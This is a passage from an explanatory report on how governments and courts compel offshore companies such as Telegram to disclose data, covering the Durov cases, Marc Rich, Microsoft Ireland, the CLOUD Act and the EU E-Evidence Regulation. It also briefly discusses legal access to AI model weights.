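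The most important number missing from Telegram's reports is how many requests it received. Suppose one country sends 10,000 requests and gets 9,000 answers, while another sends 3,000 and gets 600. Telegram would be refusing or ignoring 10% of requests from the first country and 80% from the second, but its reports would show only the 9,000 and the 600. Likewise, a rise in fulfilled requests could mean that Telegram refuses less often or that police ask more often.

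### Does Telegram now answer every government alike?

Cox describes Telegram as a company that now routinely hands over data, like other technology platforms. The figures partly support this, because the number of requests it fulfilled rose steeply in several countries, but they can't show that it treats those countries equally. In 2024, Telegram fulfilled 945 requests from Germany and 142 from the UK, according to BGNES's *Personal data of 40 Bulgarians declassified by Telegram*, which draws on Forbes. The British police may have asked less often. India accounted for about two-thirds of the requests that Telegram fulfilled in early 2025, but it is also the company's largest market.

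Telegram's own rules are better evidence on this point. They provide for selective disclosure, which means answering some authorities, or some parts of a request, while refusing or ignoring the rest. A government gets an answer only if Telegram accepts the order as valid and the alleged crime breaks Telegram's terms. Even then, Telegram says it never gives out messages. In 2018, when it introduced the clause on terror suspects, it was not considering any requests from the Russian authorities, according to The Moscow Times. Under the current policy, it could still refuse a government in that way, and its public reports would not record the refusals.

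## Which pressures changed Telegram's behaviour?

Telegram can choose which governments to answer only as long as refusing does it little harm. Some governments have made refusal more damaging by arresting its founder or threatening to shut it out of a large market. Others have used blocks and fines for years with little effect.

### The arrest in France

French investigators accused Telegram of failing to identify suspects or act against crime on its platform. The authorities opened a confidential inquiry on 8 July 2024, and police arrested Pavel Durov at Le Bourget airport near Paris on 24 August, according to Pavesi and Williams (2024). They could hold him for up to 96 hours. In that time, investigators confronted him with more than a dozen specific cases, including child abuse, drug dealing and the hiring of hitmen, according to eNCA's *Telegram boss admits 'seriousness' of French allegations*.

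Magistrates then placed Durov under formal investigation, which in France means that judges have serious evidence against a suspect but have not decided whether to hold a trial. The suspected offences include complicity in running a platform that allowed illegal transactions, and refusing to give the authorities information they needed for lawful wiretaps. Durov spent four days in custody before his release on bail of 5 million euros, according to The Journal's *Telegram's billionaire founder Pavel Durov has faced legal woes before*, and had to stay in France.

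Durov had at least four passports and many high-level contacts (Williams, 2024), but they didn't protect him once he was in France.

About a month after the arrest, Telegram widened its disclosure policy to cover suspects in any criminal case. It also switched off its People Nearby feature, which some users were suspected of using to sell drugs, and began hiding problematic content from its search results. By July 2025, people working on organised crime cases were telling the news agency AFP that Telegram cooperated better than before, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Telegram’s Durov questioned in France over alleged illegal content on app* (2025).

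The magistrates eased the restrictions on Durov in stages. He returned to Dubai in March 2025, and from July he could spend up to two weeks at a time in the United Arab Emirates. A decision of 10 November 2025 ended the travel ban and his regular visits to a police station, according to Bloomberg's *Telegram CEO’s French Travel Ban Fully Lifted By Investigators* (2025). Telegram's cooperation may have helped him, but nobody has shown that the magistrates offered him a deal.

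France got a new disclosure policy from Telegram without a trial, and nearly two years later no court has decided whether Durov committed a crime. Magistrates questioned him for a fourth time in July 2026, for more than six hours. His lawyers said afterwards that they would challenge the French courts' actions in France and at the European level, and that the investigators still had no evidence to support the charges, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Французские следователи опять допросили Дурова* (2026). They had already asked the Paris appeals court to dismiss the charges. Later that month, the Paris prosecutor's office confirmed that Durov was still under formal investigation, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Russia accuses Telegram CEO Pavel Durov of aiding terrorism* (2026) reported.

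The concession also had limits. Telegram still says it never discloses messages, and Durov has said it would leave France rather than meet French officials' demands, according to Petrov (2026), in *Павла Дурова вновь допросили во Франции*. Durov warned of terrible data leaks if Paris gained access to encrypted chats.

### Did the arrest cause the rise in disclosures?

The timing suggests that Durov's arrest changed Telegram's behaviour, and he has partly confirmed it. In December 2024 he told the magistrates that he "realised the seriousness of all the allegations" while he was in custody, though as a suspect whose movements they controlled, he had a reason to sound chastened. Telegram had been alerted before his arrest: the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children said it had sent the company 400 reports in 2023 alone. When the magistrates asked why he hadn't acted sooner, Durov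 said there was "never anything solid" in the newspapers and blamed others for reporting crimes incorrectly.

A dispute in Australia also suggests that Durov's arrest changed Telegram's behaviour. In March 2024, the country's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, asked Telegram what it was doing about terrorist and child abuse material. The answers were due in May, but Telegram sent them in October, 160 days late and about seven weeks after the arrest.

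The rise in disclosures has other possible explanations. Durov told the magistrates that Telegram had identified more than 10,000 users in what appears to be the first half of 2024. If so, it already had staff and procedures for answering requests before the arrest. It may have hired more people later in the year, when it also reported its first annual profit. Police also had more reason to send requests once Telegram had announced that it would cooperate, so it may have answered more of them without becoming more willing to disclose data.

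The arrest very probably caused the change of policy, since the change followed so soon and Telegram had kept the old clause for six years. Telegram doesn't publish the number of requests it receives, so we can't tell how much of the later rise came from greater willingness and how much from extra requests. The French sources who described better cooperation offer some evidence of willingness, though they spoke anonymously and gave no figures.

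### Losing a national market

Brazil got a faster result without arresting anyone. In March 2022, Supreme Court Justice Alexandre de Moraes ordered Telegram suspended nationwide because it had ignored court orders, including orders to block the accounts of a blogger who supported President Jair Bolsonaro. Brazil's electoral authorities had also tried for months to contact the company. Durov apologised and said the court's emails had gone to an old address. Within about two days, Telegram removed the disputed material, appointed a representative in Brazil and promised to monitor the country's 100 most popular channels. Moraes lifted the order before it took full effect.

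The next attempt, in April 2023, went differently. A federal judge suspended Telegram for giving police only part of the data they wanted on neo-Nazi groups under investigation over attacks on schools. Durov said the rest was technologically impossible to obtain. An appeals judge found the suspension disproportionate and lifted it after about three days, but kept a fine of 1 million reais a day.

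In 2022 the court had ordered Telegram to do things it plainly could do, but in 2023 the police wanted data that Telegram said it didn't have. If that was true, no penalty could have produced the data, but outsiders had no way to check. Telegram yielded again two weeks later, when Moraes gave it one hour to delete a message to Brazilian users in which it had attacked a bill on online platforms, and threatened a 72-hour suspension. It deleted the message the same day.

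Russia has tried to block Telegram twice. It first did so in April 2018, after Telegram refused to give the FSB its encryption keys. Telegram moved its traffic to addresses belonging to Amazon and Google, and the Russian regulator blocked millions of these, which disrupted many unrelated services. Russia gave up in June 2020. According to the regulator, as Stone recounts, Durov had by then signalled that he would help counter extremism and terrorism, so Russia may have gained some cooperation, although it didn't get the keys.

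Russia's second block has been more effective. The Berkman Klein Center's *Russia blocked Telegram* shows access faltering from about 15 March 2026, using volunteers' measurements collected by OONI, a project that tracks internet censorship. By July, according to Reuters's *Russia charges Telegram founder Durov with aiding terrorism* (2026), Russians could reach the service only through a VPN, and the authorities were blocking many VPNs too.

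On 29 July 2026, the FSB charged Durov with aiding terrorism, which carries up to life in prison. It accused Telegram of failing to remove channels, chats and bots that Ukrainian intelligence had allegedly used to organise attacks. Telegram replied on X with a picture of Durov raising his middle finger.

Telegram had less to gain by giving in to Russia than to Brazil, because Russia had already taken away most of its market there, while Brazil could still threaten to do so. Russia may also no longer need Telegram to cooperate, because it is promoting its own messaging app, MAX, whose stated policy is to share user data with the authorities on request. The block can succeed in moving Russians to MAX even if Telegram never removes a channel. Authorities in 16 countries have restricted access to Telegram at some point, according to Kommersant's *Какие претензии предъявляли к Telegram в России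 и за рубежом* (2026).

Russia's charge against Durov is also harder to enforce than the French one. Dubai has friendly relations with Moscow, but handing him over could damage its reputation as a place to do business, as Reuters points out. The FSB says it is putting him on an international wanted list. That could make some countries risky for him to visit, but Russia can't question him while he stays away.

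### A copyright case in India

The Delhi High Court directly addressed the argument that foreign servers put data out of reach. Neetu Singh, who produces books and lectures for competitive exams, found pirated copies of her work in Telegram channels. She sued Telegram FZ-LLC, the group's Dubai company. Telegram took down channels she identified, but new ones kept appearing, so she asked the court to make Telegram name the people behind them.

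Telegram answered that the data was on servers in Singapore and that Singapore's data protection law prohibited Telegram from disclosing it. The court rejected this argument in its order of 30 August 2022 in *Neetu Singh v. Telegram FZ LLC*. The copying had harmed an Indian copyright owner in India, and the court reasoned that she would have no real remedy if Telegram could hide the infringers by storing their details abroad. It also read Singapore's law as allowing disclosure for legal proceedings. It gave Telegram two weeks to supply the phone numbers, IP addresses and email addresses it held, in a sealed envelope.

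By late November, Telegram had given the court the names, phone numbers and IP addresses of some channels' administrators. The process took about twelve weeks and involved one court. At the time, Telegram's privacy policy mentioned disclosing such data only for terror suspects, but Singh's case was about exam notes. Nobody in Singapore had to approve the order or seize a server, because Telegram could retrieve the data itself and didn't want to defy a court in its largest market.

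### The token sale

Telegram's most expensive defeat was over fundraising rather than user data. In 2018 it raised $1.7 billion from 175 buyers by selling rights to a planned digital currency called the Gram. In October 2019, a few weeks before Telegram was due to deliver the Grams, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued to block the delivery. The SEC argued that the sale was an unregistered offering of securities, which are investments that a company must register with the regulator before selling to the public.

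The defendants were Telegram Group Inc. in the British Virgin Islands and a subsidiary set up to issue the currency. Their location didn't protect them, because 39 of the buyers were American and had paid about $425 million. Telegram chose to defend the case in New York, where ignoring it would have meant losing by default.

Telegram then had to hand over bank records, which the SEC had demanded to find out how the company had spent the buyers' money. Telegram called the demand a fishing expedition and said that foreign privacy laws made it burdensome to comply. In January 2020, Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered it to produce the records by late February, but let it redact details that those laws protected.

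In March 2020, Castel barred Telegram from delivering any Grams. Telegram asked him to limit the ban to American buyers, since about three-quarters of the money had come from elsewhere. He refused because foreign buyers could resell their Grams to Americans, and he doubted that Telegram could prevent this on a system designed to keep its users anonymous. Telegram abandoned the project in May. In June, about eight months after the case began, it agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to return more than $1.2 billion to investors and pay an $18.5 million penalty.

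Durov objected that an American court had decided what people in other countries could buy. In his post announcing the end of the project, he wrote that the United States could use its control over the dollar to close any bank account in the world, and its control over Apple and Google to remove apps from their stores.

### Removal from the App Store

Apple can remove an app without going to court. On 3 August 2026 it took Telegram out of the App Store after its reviewers found child sexual abuse material on the service. Telegram deleted the material and banned the user who had posted it, and Apple restored the app the same evening (Mendes, 2026, *Telegram briefly pulled from the App Store over child sexual abuse material*). Durov blamed "extortionists" and complained that Apple had removed the app before contacting his team (Combs, 2026, *Telegram's Durov says 'extortionists' pushed Apple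 to remove messaging platform*).

This was the fastest result, though Apple asked for little. Telegram says it already bans child abuse material, so it gave up nothing by complying. People who already have an app can usually keep using it after a removal, but a long removal would stop new iPhone users from installing Telegram and existing ones from getting updates. Governments can also order removals, as the Chinese authorities did in 2024, when Apple removed Telegram from its Chinese store.

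### Fines and findings

Germany's experience shows that a fine can achieve little on its own. German law required large social networks to provide a way to report illegal content and to name someone in Germany to receive official letters. From April 2021, the Federal Office of Justice tried to deliver its letters to Telegram in Dubai, but failed even with help from the Emirati authorities. It then published a notice in Germany's official gazette, after which a German law firm came forward to represent Telegram. In October 2022, the office fined Telegram FZ-LLC a total of 5.125 million euros. Telegram could contest the fines, and it is unclear whether it has ever paid.

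Germany had more success with a different threat. In January 2022, Interior Minister Nancy Faeser raised the possibility of shutting Telegram down and said she wanted Apple and Google to remove it from their app stores. The next month, German media reported that Telegram had blocked 64 channels at the request of the Federal Criminal Police Office. Germany and Telegram had also begun talking by then, so the threat may not have been the only reason.

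In Australia, the eSafety Commissioner fined Telegram just under 1 million Australian dollars in February 2025 for sending its answers late. Telegram called the fine unfair and said it would appeal. It is unclear whether Telegram has paid. Digital Journal's *Australian regulator says Telegram breached online safety law* (30 July 2026) reported a further finding against the company. Russia has also fined Telegram repeatedly, but the fines have not made it follow Russian rules.

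A fine works only if the state can collect it, which is hard when a company has no bank account, office or paying customers in the country. The SEC's penalty was different because it was part of a settlement that let Telegram end a case over $1.7 billion.

### Where pressure worked and where it failed

| Case | Demand | What Telegram stood to lose | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 2018–20 | Encryption keys | Russian market | Refused; block failed | Two years, without the keys |
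| United States, 2019–20 | No delivery of Grams | $1.7 billion project | Project abandoned, money returned | About eight months |
| Brazil, March 2022 | Removals and a local representative | Brazilian market | Complied | About two days |
| India, 2022 | Identities of copyright infringers | Standing in its largest market | Disclosed some identities | About twelve weeks |
| Germany, 2022 | Complaints system and a local contact | 5.125 million euros | Contested | Payment unclear |
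| Brazil, April 2023 | Data on neo-Nazi groups | Brazilian market and daily fines | Partial data; court lifted block | Three days, without the rest |
| France, 2024 | Data on suspects and more moderation | Durov's freedom | New disclosure policy | About one month |
| Apple, 2026 | Removal of abuse material | Place in the App Store | Complied | Same evening |
| Russia, 2026 | Removal of channels and bots | What remained of the Russian market | Refused | Unresolved |

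In every successful case, a single government or company changed Telegram's behaviour by threatening something that Telegram valued and could lose quickly. It left Telegram to find the data or remove the material. None of these governments or companies collected court orders in several countries, seized parts of an encryption key or needed to know where the servers were.

The size of the demand mattered as well. Telegram gave up phone numbers, posts and an unlaunched currency. It refused to hand over encryption keys, as doing so would have broken its main promise to users everywhere. The two Russian cases suggest that Telegram will give up even a large market to protect that promise, or to avoid being seen to work for the FSB.

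The table covers only nine cases, all of which became public. If Telegram quietly gives in to some governments or ignores others, those cases would not appear in it. The cases also differ in too many ways to show which threat had the most effect.

### The same levers in Russia's hands

Civil-liberties advocates object that a persecuting government can use these pressures as easily as a democratic one. The French and Russian cases against Durov both hold him responsible for crimes that other people committed on Telegram. The FSB says that 46 people aged 12 to 22 were recruited through a dating bot to commit arson and attack police officers. Any government would want to stop such crimes, but Russia brought the charge during a wider campaign in which it has banned Facebook, Instagram and X. Its authorities have also suppressed nearly all attempts to protest against the restrictions on Telegram.

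Durov had already seen at VKontakte what Russia could do to a company within its reach. He and his brother had founded the site, the country's largest social network, and ran it from St Petersburg. In 2014 he wrote that the FSB had demanded the personal data of people organising Ukrainian protest groups on it, and that he had refused. He sold his stake under pressure and left Russia, and companies friendly to the Kremlin took control of VKontakte. The best argument for Telegram's structure is that an offshore company might have protected those organisers.

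The structure has not always protected Russian dissidents either. During the parliamentary election of September 2021, Telegram blocked a bot that opposition leader Alexei Navalny's team used to recommend candidates. Apple and Google had just removed Navalny's app from their stores under Russian pressure. Durov said that Telegram was respecting Russia's ban on campaigning during voting. He also called the app's removal a dangerous precedent and acknowledged that app developers depend on Apple and Google.

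Defenders of the French case reply that the courts distinguish it from Russian prosecutions. President Emmanuel Macron said that the arrest was "in no way a political decision" and that the judges would decide the case, according to Fortune (2024). Durov's lawyers can challenge the charges before judges independent of the government, a protection that a Russian defendant accused of terrorism lacks. Telegram has already succeeded in court elsewhere, winning its appeal against the Brazilian suspension in 2023.

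This is a good reason to treat a French order differently from a Russian one, but it doesn't make the pressures any safer. An arrest, a block or an app store removal hurts a company before an appeal court has reviewed it, and Durov spent more than a year under travel restrictions without a trial. Telegram can defy Moscow mainly because Durov lives elsewhere and has the money to do without the Russian market. If governments made offshore companies easier to compel, they would also weaken its defence against Moscow, unless the new powers applied only to orders that an independent court had reviewed.

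## When can a court order reach data stored in another country?

In the Delhi copyright case, an Indian court ordered Telegram to produce data that the company said it kept in Singapore. American courts were making similar orders long before cloud storage existed. They ask whether a company has possession, custody or control of the material. A company that can obtain the material must produce it, wherever it is stored. The court also needs jurisdiction over the company, which is often harder to establish.

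### Marc Rich's oil records

Marc Rich & Co., a Swiss commodities trader, had no branch office in the United States but owned a subsidiary that did business in New York. In 1982, a federal grand jury was investigating whether the subsidiary had moved at least $20 million of taxable income to its Swiss parent. Prosecutors served the subsidiary with a subpoena ordering the parent to produce its records of oil deals.

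The parent replied that an American court had no power over it and that Swiss law forbade it to hand over the records. Judge Leonard Sand rejected both arguments and set a fine of $50,000 for each day the company refused. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld his order in *In the Matter of a Grand Jury Subpoena Directed to Marc Rich* (1983) and stated the rule: "The test for the production of documents is control, not location."

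The judges spent most of their opinion on jurisdiction. The suspected tax evasion would have harmed the United States, and the parent would have carried it out with its New York subsidiary. Five people were directors of both companies, and two of them lived in the United States. To get the records, prosecutors only had to show a reasonable probability that they could later prove these facts.

According to Time, Marc Rich and his partner, Pincus Green, secretly sold their firm's American subsidiary to other officers of the firm in early August 1983 and changed its name, apparently to escape further fines. Sand threatened to freeze $55 million of the company's US assets, and Rich promised to deliver the documents. Three days later, customs officers stopped a Swissair jet about to leave New York for Zurich and found two trunks full of the documents on board. The company had paid $3.8 million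 in fines by the time payments were suspended later that year.

By then the company had agreed not to use Swiss law as an excuse again, but the Swiss authorities invoked it themselves, ordering the company not to comply and seizing documents three times. When the case returned to the appeals court, the judges held the company to its agreement. But they also accepted, in *In Re Marc Rich & Co., A.G* (1984), that a court can't use daily fines to make somebody do the impossible. If the company could prove that the Swiss government had the papers, the fines would have to stop. The judges sent the case back to Sand to find out.

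The companies then settled. CNN Money (1988) reports that Rich's company pleaded guilty to tax evasion in 1984 and paid $172 million, while Time's *A fugitive's $200 million debt* puts the whole settlement at nearly $200 million. Rich and Green stayed in Switzerland and never stood trial. Swiss authorities had also opened a criminal case against the two men and others for trying to comply with the American order. *Swiss Authorities Drop Criminal Case Against Marc Rich* (Zagaris, 1985) reports that they dropped the case in 1985.

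### Bank records in the Caribbean

The Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank with over 1,200 branches, offices and agencies in 46 countries, had a much larger American presence. In March 1983, a grand jury investigating drug and tax offences served its Miami office with a subpoena for records from its branches in the Bahamas and the Cayman Islands. The bank answered that secrecy laws in both places forbade disclosure. It asked a Cayman court for permission to produce the records, but the court refused and ordered it not to.

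A Florida judge fined the bank $25,000 a day from 14 November 1983. The Bahamian Attorney General had given his permission three days before that date, and the Governor of the Cayman Islands gave his three days after it. The bank then handed over the Cayman records at once, but it kept finding more Bahamian records until late January, many of them in an unlabelled box in an archive room. By then it owed $1,825,000.

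The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit upheld the fine in *In Re Grand Jury Proceedings the Bank of Nova Scotia* (1984). Only $100,000 of it related to days when the Cayman records were also missing. The rest was for a careless search in the Bahamas, where the government no longer objected. The total therefore overstates what the bank paid for obeying a foreign secrecy law, although the court held that such a law was no excuse. Both island governments relented within days of the fine's start, which suggests that it put pressure on them.

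American prosecutors still use this method. *Obtaining Records from a Foreign Bank* explains that they can subpoena any US branch of a foreign bank for records the bank keeps in its home country, and that lawyers call these demands "Bank of Nova Scotia subpoenas".

### Emails in Dublin

In December 2013, a US judge approved a warrant for an MSN email account after finding probable cause to believe somebody was using it for drug trafficking. The government served the warrant on Microsoft at its headquarters in Washington State. Microsoft handed over the account details it stored in the United States but not the emails, which were in a data centre in Dublin. Microsoft had stored them there automatically because of the country the user gave when signing up, which the company hadn't checked.

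Microsoft could retrieve the emails from some of its American offices with a database program, without sending anyone to Ireland. Citing the Marc Rich ruling, the government argued that the warrant worked like a subpoena because it required a company to produce something it controlled. Microsoft replied that Congress had chosen the word "warrant" in the Stored Communications Act of 1986, and that American warrants had traditionally applied only within the country.

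In *Microsoft v. United States* (2016), the Second Circuit, which had ruled against Marc Rich, sided with Microsoft. American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise, and the court found nothing in the 1986 Act to suggest that Congress meant its warrants to apply overseas. The judges also reasoned that the Act was mainly about protecting users' privacy, and that the invasion of privacy would happen in Ireland, where the emails were stored.

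One of the three judges, Gerard Lynch, agreed reluctantly. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the government's request for the Supreme Court to hear the case, Wall, Blanco and colleagues report that he wrote he had no illusion that the result was "a rational policy outcome". The government had first asked the appeals court to reconsider, but the judges split four to four, which left the ruling in place. The dissenters thought the location of the servers was irrelevant. Judge Dennis Jacobs wrote that Microsoft "need only touch some keys" at its headquarters, and Judge José Cabranes warned that an American criminal could hide his emails from the government by claiming to live abroad.

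For about twenty months, a company could store data abroad and cite this ruling to protect it. The ruling bound only federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and many courts elsewhere disagreed with it. Some providers still refused to produce foreign data even when the crime and the suspect were American, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019).

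Congress ended the dispute in March 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires a provider to produce data within its possession, custody or control whether the data is inside or outside the United States. The government obtained a new warrant under that law, and in April the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed *United States v. Microsoft Corporation* because the two sides no longer had a dispute. The Court never decided which side was right about the 1986 Act.

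### The conditions of the CLOUD Act

The Act applies only to companies that let users communicate or that offer the public computer storage and processing. According to the Justice Department, these include email, phone, social media and cloud storage companies, but a shop doesn't qualify just because it sells things online.

The company must also be subject to US jurisdiction, which the Act did not extend. If the company is abroad, a court considers how far it has directed its business at the United States, for instance by advertising to Americans, and how many Americans use its service. Telegram left this question unresolved when it denied being subject to US jurisdiction. Finally, the company must control the data. A US parent may control data that its foreign subsidiary holds, depending on the facts of each case.

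The Act also gives the government no new power to make a provider decrypt messages, so it does not help the government read Telegram's secret chats, for which the company has no key.

The Justice Department maintains that the Act only restored a long-standing rule, although an appeals court had rejected that view of the older statute. The department is right that other countries also claim the power to order companies to produce data stored abroad, and it lists Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Canada, France, Ireland and the United Kingdom among them. The Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty with more than 60 members at the time, requires each member to have such a power over people and companies in its territory. A company that moves its servers from the United States to France is still subject to American orders as long as it does business in the United States, and the move gives the French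 government a second way to reach the data.

The US *CLOUD Act* (2018) also allows agreements with other countries in which each side removes the legal barriers that stop its companies from answering the other's orders. If two British residents use an American email service to plan a crime, British police can send a British order straight to the company without a US warrant. The agreement with the United Kingdom took effect in October 2022 and the one with Australia in January 2024.

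The Act limits which states can have an agreement and what they can ask for. The Attorney General must certify that the other state has strong protections for privacy and civil liberties. That state's orders must concern serious crime, name a specific person, account or device, and be open to review by a judge or another independent authority. They can't target Americans or anyone in the United States. An agreement lets a company comply without breaking its own country's law, but doesn't oblige it to. The requesting state has to enforce the order under its own law.

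### When another country forbids disclosure

A blocking law forbids a company to give certain information to foreign authorities. A company that receives a foreign order for such information may face punishment whether it complies or refuses. American judges handle this conflict through comity, the respect that one country's courts show for another country's laws. In the Bank of Nova Scotia case, they weighed factors from a summary of American foreign relations law.

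| Factor | How the judges applied it |
|---|---|
| Vital interests of each state | The United States needed to trace drug money. Cayman secrecy law had many exceptions and was not meant to shelter crime. |
| Hardship for the company | The bank had chosen to do business in both countries and accepted the risk of conflicting orders. |
| Where the required conduct takes place | The bank would give the records to a grand jury in the United States, even though they came from abroad. |
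| Nationality of the company | The bank was Canadian but had a "pervasive" American presence. |

The judges had little sympathy for a bank facing conflicting demands from two governments. They quoted an older ruling that a bank unable to "serve two masters" should perhaps give up the privileges it received from one of them. A company with a small American business might follow that advice and leave the US market, but few with a large one could.

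Other American judges have given foreign law more weight. In 1987, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. overturned a contempt order against a bank in a dispute over subpoenaed records held abroad, according to *U.S. Court of Appeals for District of Columbia Differs with 11th Circuit* (Abbell, 1987). The bank was not itself under suspicion, and complying would have required it to break another country's law inside that country. This leaves some room for a blocking-law defence by a company that merely holds somebody else's records, but much less for one that is itself under investigation, as Marc Rich was.

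The CLOUD Act gave providers a formal way to object when an order conflicts with another country's law, but only if that country has an agreement with the United States and gives companies similar rights to object. The provider has 14 days to ask a court to cancel or change an order for the content of messages. It must reasonably believe that the customer is not American and doesn't live in the United States, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the other country's law. The judge then weighs factors including both governments' interests, the penalties the provider faces abroad, the customer's ties to the United States, and whether investigators could get the data in a less harmful way. The provider must preserve the data in the meantime but usually doesn't have to hand it over.

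For conflicts with any other country's law, judges still use the older balancing test, which Bitkower and Orpett consider more ambiguous. This difference gives other governments a reason to make an agreement with the United States, because without one, American courts are not guaranteed to consider their blocking laws.

Canadian courts face the same problem in a dispute with OVH, a French cloud company. In 2024, Canadian police obtained an order for customer data linked to OVH servers in France, the United Kingdom and Australia. OVH, which has a Canadian subsidiary, argued that a French blocking law prohibited it from answering and that Canada should request the data through its treaty with France. The Ontario Court of Justice rejected these arguments in September 2025 and told OVH to comply. OVH then asked a higher Ontario court to review the decision.

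French officials worry that US authorities could obtain data that American companies store in France. In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US authorities without France's approval. He said under oath that he could not, but that this had never happened. His answer follows from the control test, under which a data centre in France doesn't protect the data if Microsoft's American parent company can retrieve it.

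### Europe's rule about customers

Belgium went further than the United States by treating service to local customers as enough to require a foreign company to hand over data. In 2007, a Belgian prosecutor asked Yahoo to identify the people behind email accounts that fraudsters had used. Yahoo had no office or staff in Belgium and told the prosecutor to go through the US authorities. A criminal court convicted Yahoo of failing to cooperate, two appeal courts acquitted it, and a third convicted it.

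In December 2015, Belgium's highest court upheld Yahoo's conviction and a fine of 44,000 euros. The judges reasoned that Yahoo took an active part in Belgian economic life because it used a Belgian web address and showed users local advertising. They also held that the order did not require Belgian officials to do anything abroad, because Yahoo had to deliver the data in Belgium. The case took eight years, and the fine was trivial for a company of Yahoo's size.

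The EU's E-Evidence Regulation gives member states a faster and more expensive version of this power. *EU e-Evidence* (Judge-Raza, 2026) calls it a major change in how European authorities obtain evidence across borders. Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2026) reports that by late September 2026, authorities had begun sending orders with the ten-day deadline directly to providers in other member states, even though some member states were still adopting the laws they need to apply the system.

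Portugal's new law gives providers with no establishment in the EU six months to appoint a representative to receive these orders, and allows fines of up to 2% of worldwide turnover, according to The Portugal Brief's *A New Law Lets Judicial Authorities Anywhere in the EU Demand Data* (2026). Many of the orders will probably go to Ireland, which The Irish Times' *New EU rules on sharing of digital evidence put Ireland at centre* (2026) describes as a hub for large technology companies that holds vast quantities of relevant data.

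Under the Regulation, a provider can object that an order conflicts with the law of a country outside the EU, and a court in the state that issued the order may then have to weigh the two laws. The provider can't object solely because the data is stored outside the EU. The same is true under the CLOUD Act.

Some privacy campaigners object that the new system removes a useful check. Under the old procedures, a Swedish authority could examine a foreign request before a Swedish company answered it. Alexandersson (2026), in *Nu kan utländska myndigheter begära ut din persondata*, points out that companies must now release some kinds of data even if the conduct under investigation is legal in Sweden, and that Swedish authorities often don't have to be told. He thinks it is naive to base the Regulation on the assumption that every member state respects the rule of law. Orders for the content of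 messages have stronger safeguards, including a judge's approval, so his criticism applies mainly to data that identifies users, though that may be the data whose release dissidents have most reason to fear.

### How long treaty requests take

A government without power over the company usually has to request help from the state where the data or the company is located. The committee that oversees the Budapest Convention found in 2014 that answers normally took between 6 and 24 months. When the European Commission proposed the E-Evidence Regulation in 2018, it gave an average of ten months for mutual legal assistance and a maximum of 120 days for the European Investigation Order, a quicker procedure between member states. These official figures are several years old, and the time in a particular case depends on the country and on how complicated the request is.

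Demand for electronic evidence held in another country has continued to grow. More than half of criminal investigations now involve a request for it, according to a report by the EU agencies Europol and Eurojust, summarised in *Europol warns sharp rise in data requests exposes fragility of global evidence* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

A faster procedure may also exclude the offence under investigation. In 1982, the Cayman Islands offered to let the United States request bank records through the Cayman police commissioner, and expected to answer within a month. But the offer excluded tax offences, and the Bank of Nova Scotia investigation concerned tax as well as drugs. The United States never agreed to give up its subpoenas in exchange.

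Companies can make treaty requests even harder by splitting data between countries, as Telegram says it does with its encryption keys. The Justice Department acknowledges that a government may not know which country to ask, and that the data may have moved by the time anyone reads the request. It argues that this is a reason to send the order to the company instead. Splitting data can therefore defeat a treaty request, but it does not protect the data from a court that has power over the company.

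### What offshore placement achieves in law

Storing data abroad gives a company almost no legal protection from the government of a country where it has staff or assets. The government can order people it can reach to retrieve the data, and can fine the company or seize its property if they refuse. If the company has only customers in the country, the law varies. EU rules require a company to appoint a representative if it offers a service there, while an American court would look more closely at the company's ties to the United States. If a company has no staff, assets or customers in the country, it can usually make the government wait for a treaty request or do without the data.

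A company may need little presence in a country for a court there to reach records it stores abroad. In a US investigation into breaches of sanctions on North Korea, prosecutors demanded records that three Chinese banks kept in China. Two of the banks had US branches. The third had none, but it held accounts at American banks to process dollar payments, and a US statute allows the government to demand a foreign bank's records on that basis.

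The banks argued that Chinese law required the U.S. government to request the records through the treaty between the United States and China. In March 2019, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered the banks to produce them. None did, and the government asked for a fine of $50,000 a day against each. The judge held all three in contempt, and an appeals court upheld her decision that July. The third bank had no staff, branches or documents in the United States, but it still needed access to dollars.

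Marc Rich's case is a hard one of the opposite kind. His company had a subsidiary and a great deal of money in New York, so it should have had no protection, but the Swiss government seized some of the documents, and the American judges accepted that this could end the daily fines. A court can use a company's assets to punish it, but may not get the documents if a foreign state steps in. Rich's companies still paid nearly $200 million, and Rich himself could not safely return to the United States until President Clinton pardoned him in 2001.

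An offshore company therefore gets the most protection when it has little to lose in the country demanding the data and its host government is willing to defend it. Almost all large companies have a lot to lose in their main markets, and they can't count on a host government to defend them, since the Bahamas and the Cayman Islands both eventually allowed disclosure.

### Customer records and model weights

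The CLOUD Act and the E-Evidence Regulation mainly concern data that a company holds for its users, and governments can use them only in criminal matters. An AI developer's own model weights are neither a customer's message nor a record about a customer, but a developer that stores its weights with a cloud company is itself a customer of that company. The US government might be able to get a warrant requiring the cloud company to produce the weights, even from a data centre abroad, if it had probable cause to believe they were evidence of a crime. The Justice Department advises prosecutors to ask the business that owns the data before going to the cloud company, if this is practical and won't harm the investigation.

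A grand jury subpoena has a wider scope because it covers a company's own records. Marc Rich had to produce files on its own oil deals, and the control test doesn't depend on whether a file contains a contract, an email or a set of numbers. A US grand jury investigating a developer could probably demand weights that the developer's American staff can download from a foreign server, but it would need a possible crime to investigate. A regulator that wants to examine a model before anything has gone wrong needs a separate inspection power under AI law.

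## How have other companies fared when they claimed to be out of reach?

Like Telegram, other companies have told governments that they were out of reach. Some cited where their servers or offices were, others cited their inability to read their users' data, and two AI companies told European regulators that European law didn't apply to them.

### A data haven in the North Sea

In 2000, American entrepreneurs launched HavenCo on an old anti-aircraft platform seven miles off the British coast. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, had occupied the platform in the 1960s and declared it the Principality of Sealand. *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012) describes how HavenCo's founders moved onto the platform and wanted to run a "data haven" there, which would store customers' data beyond the reach of any other country.

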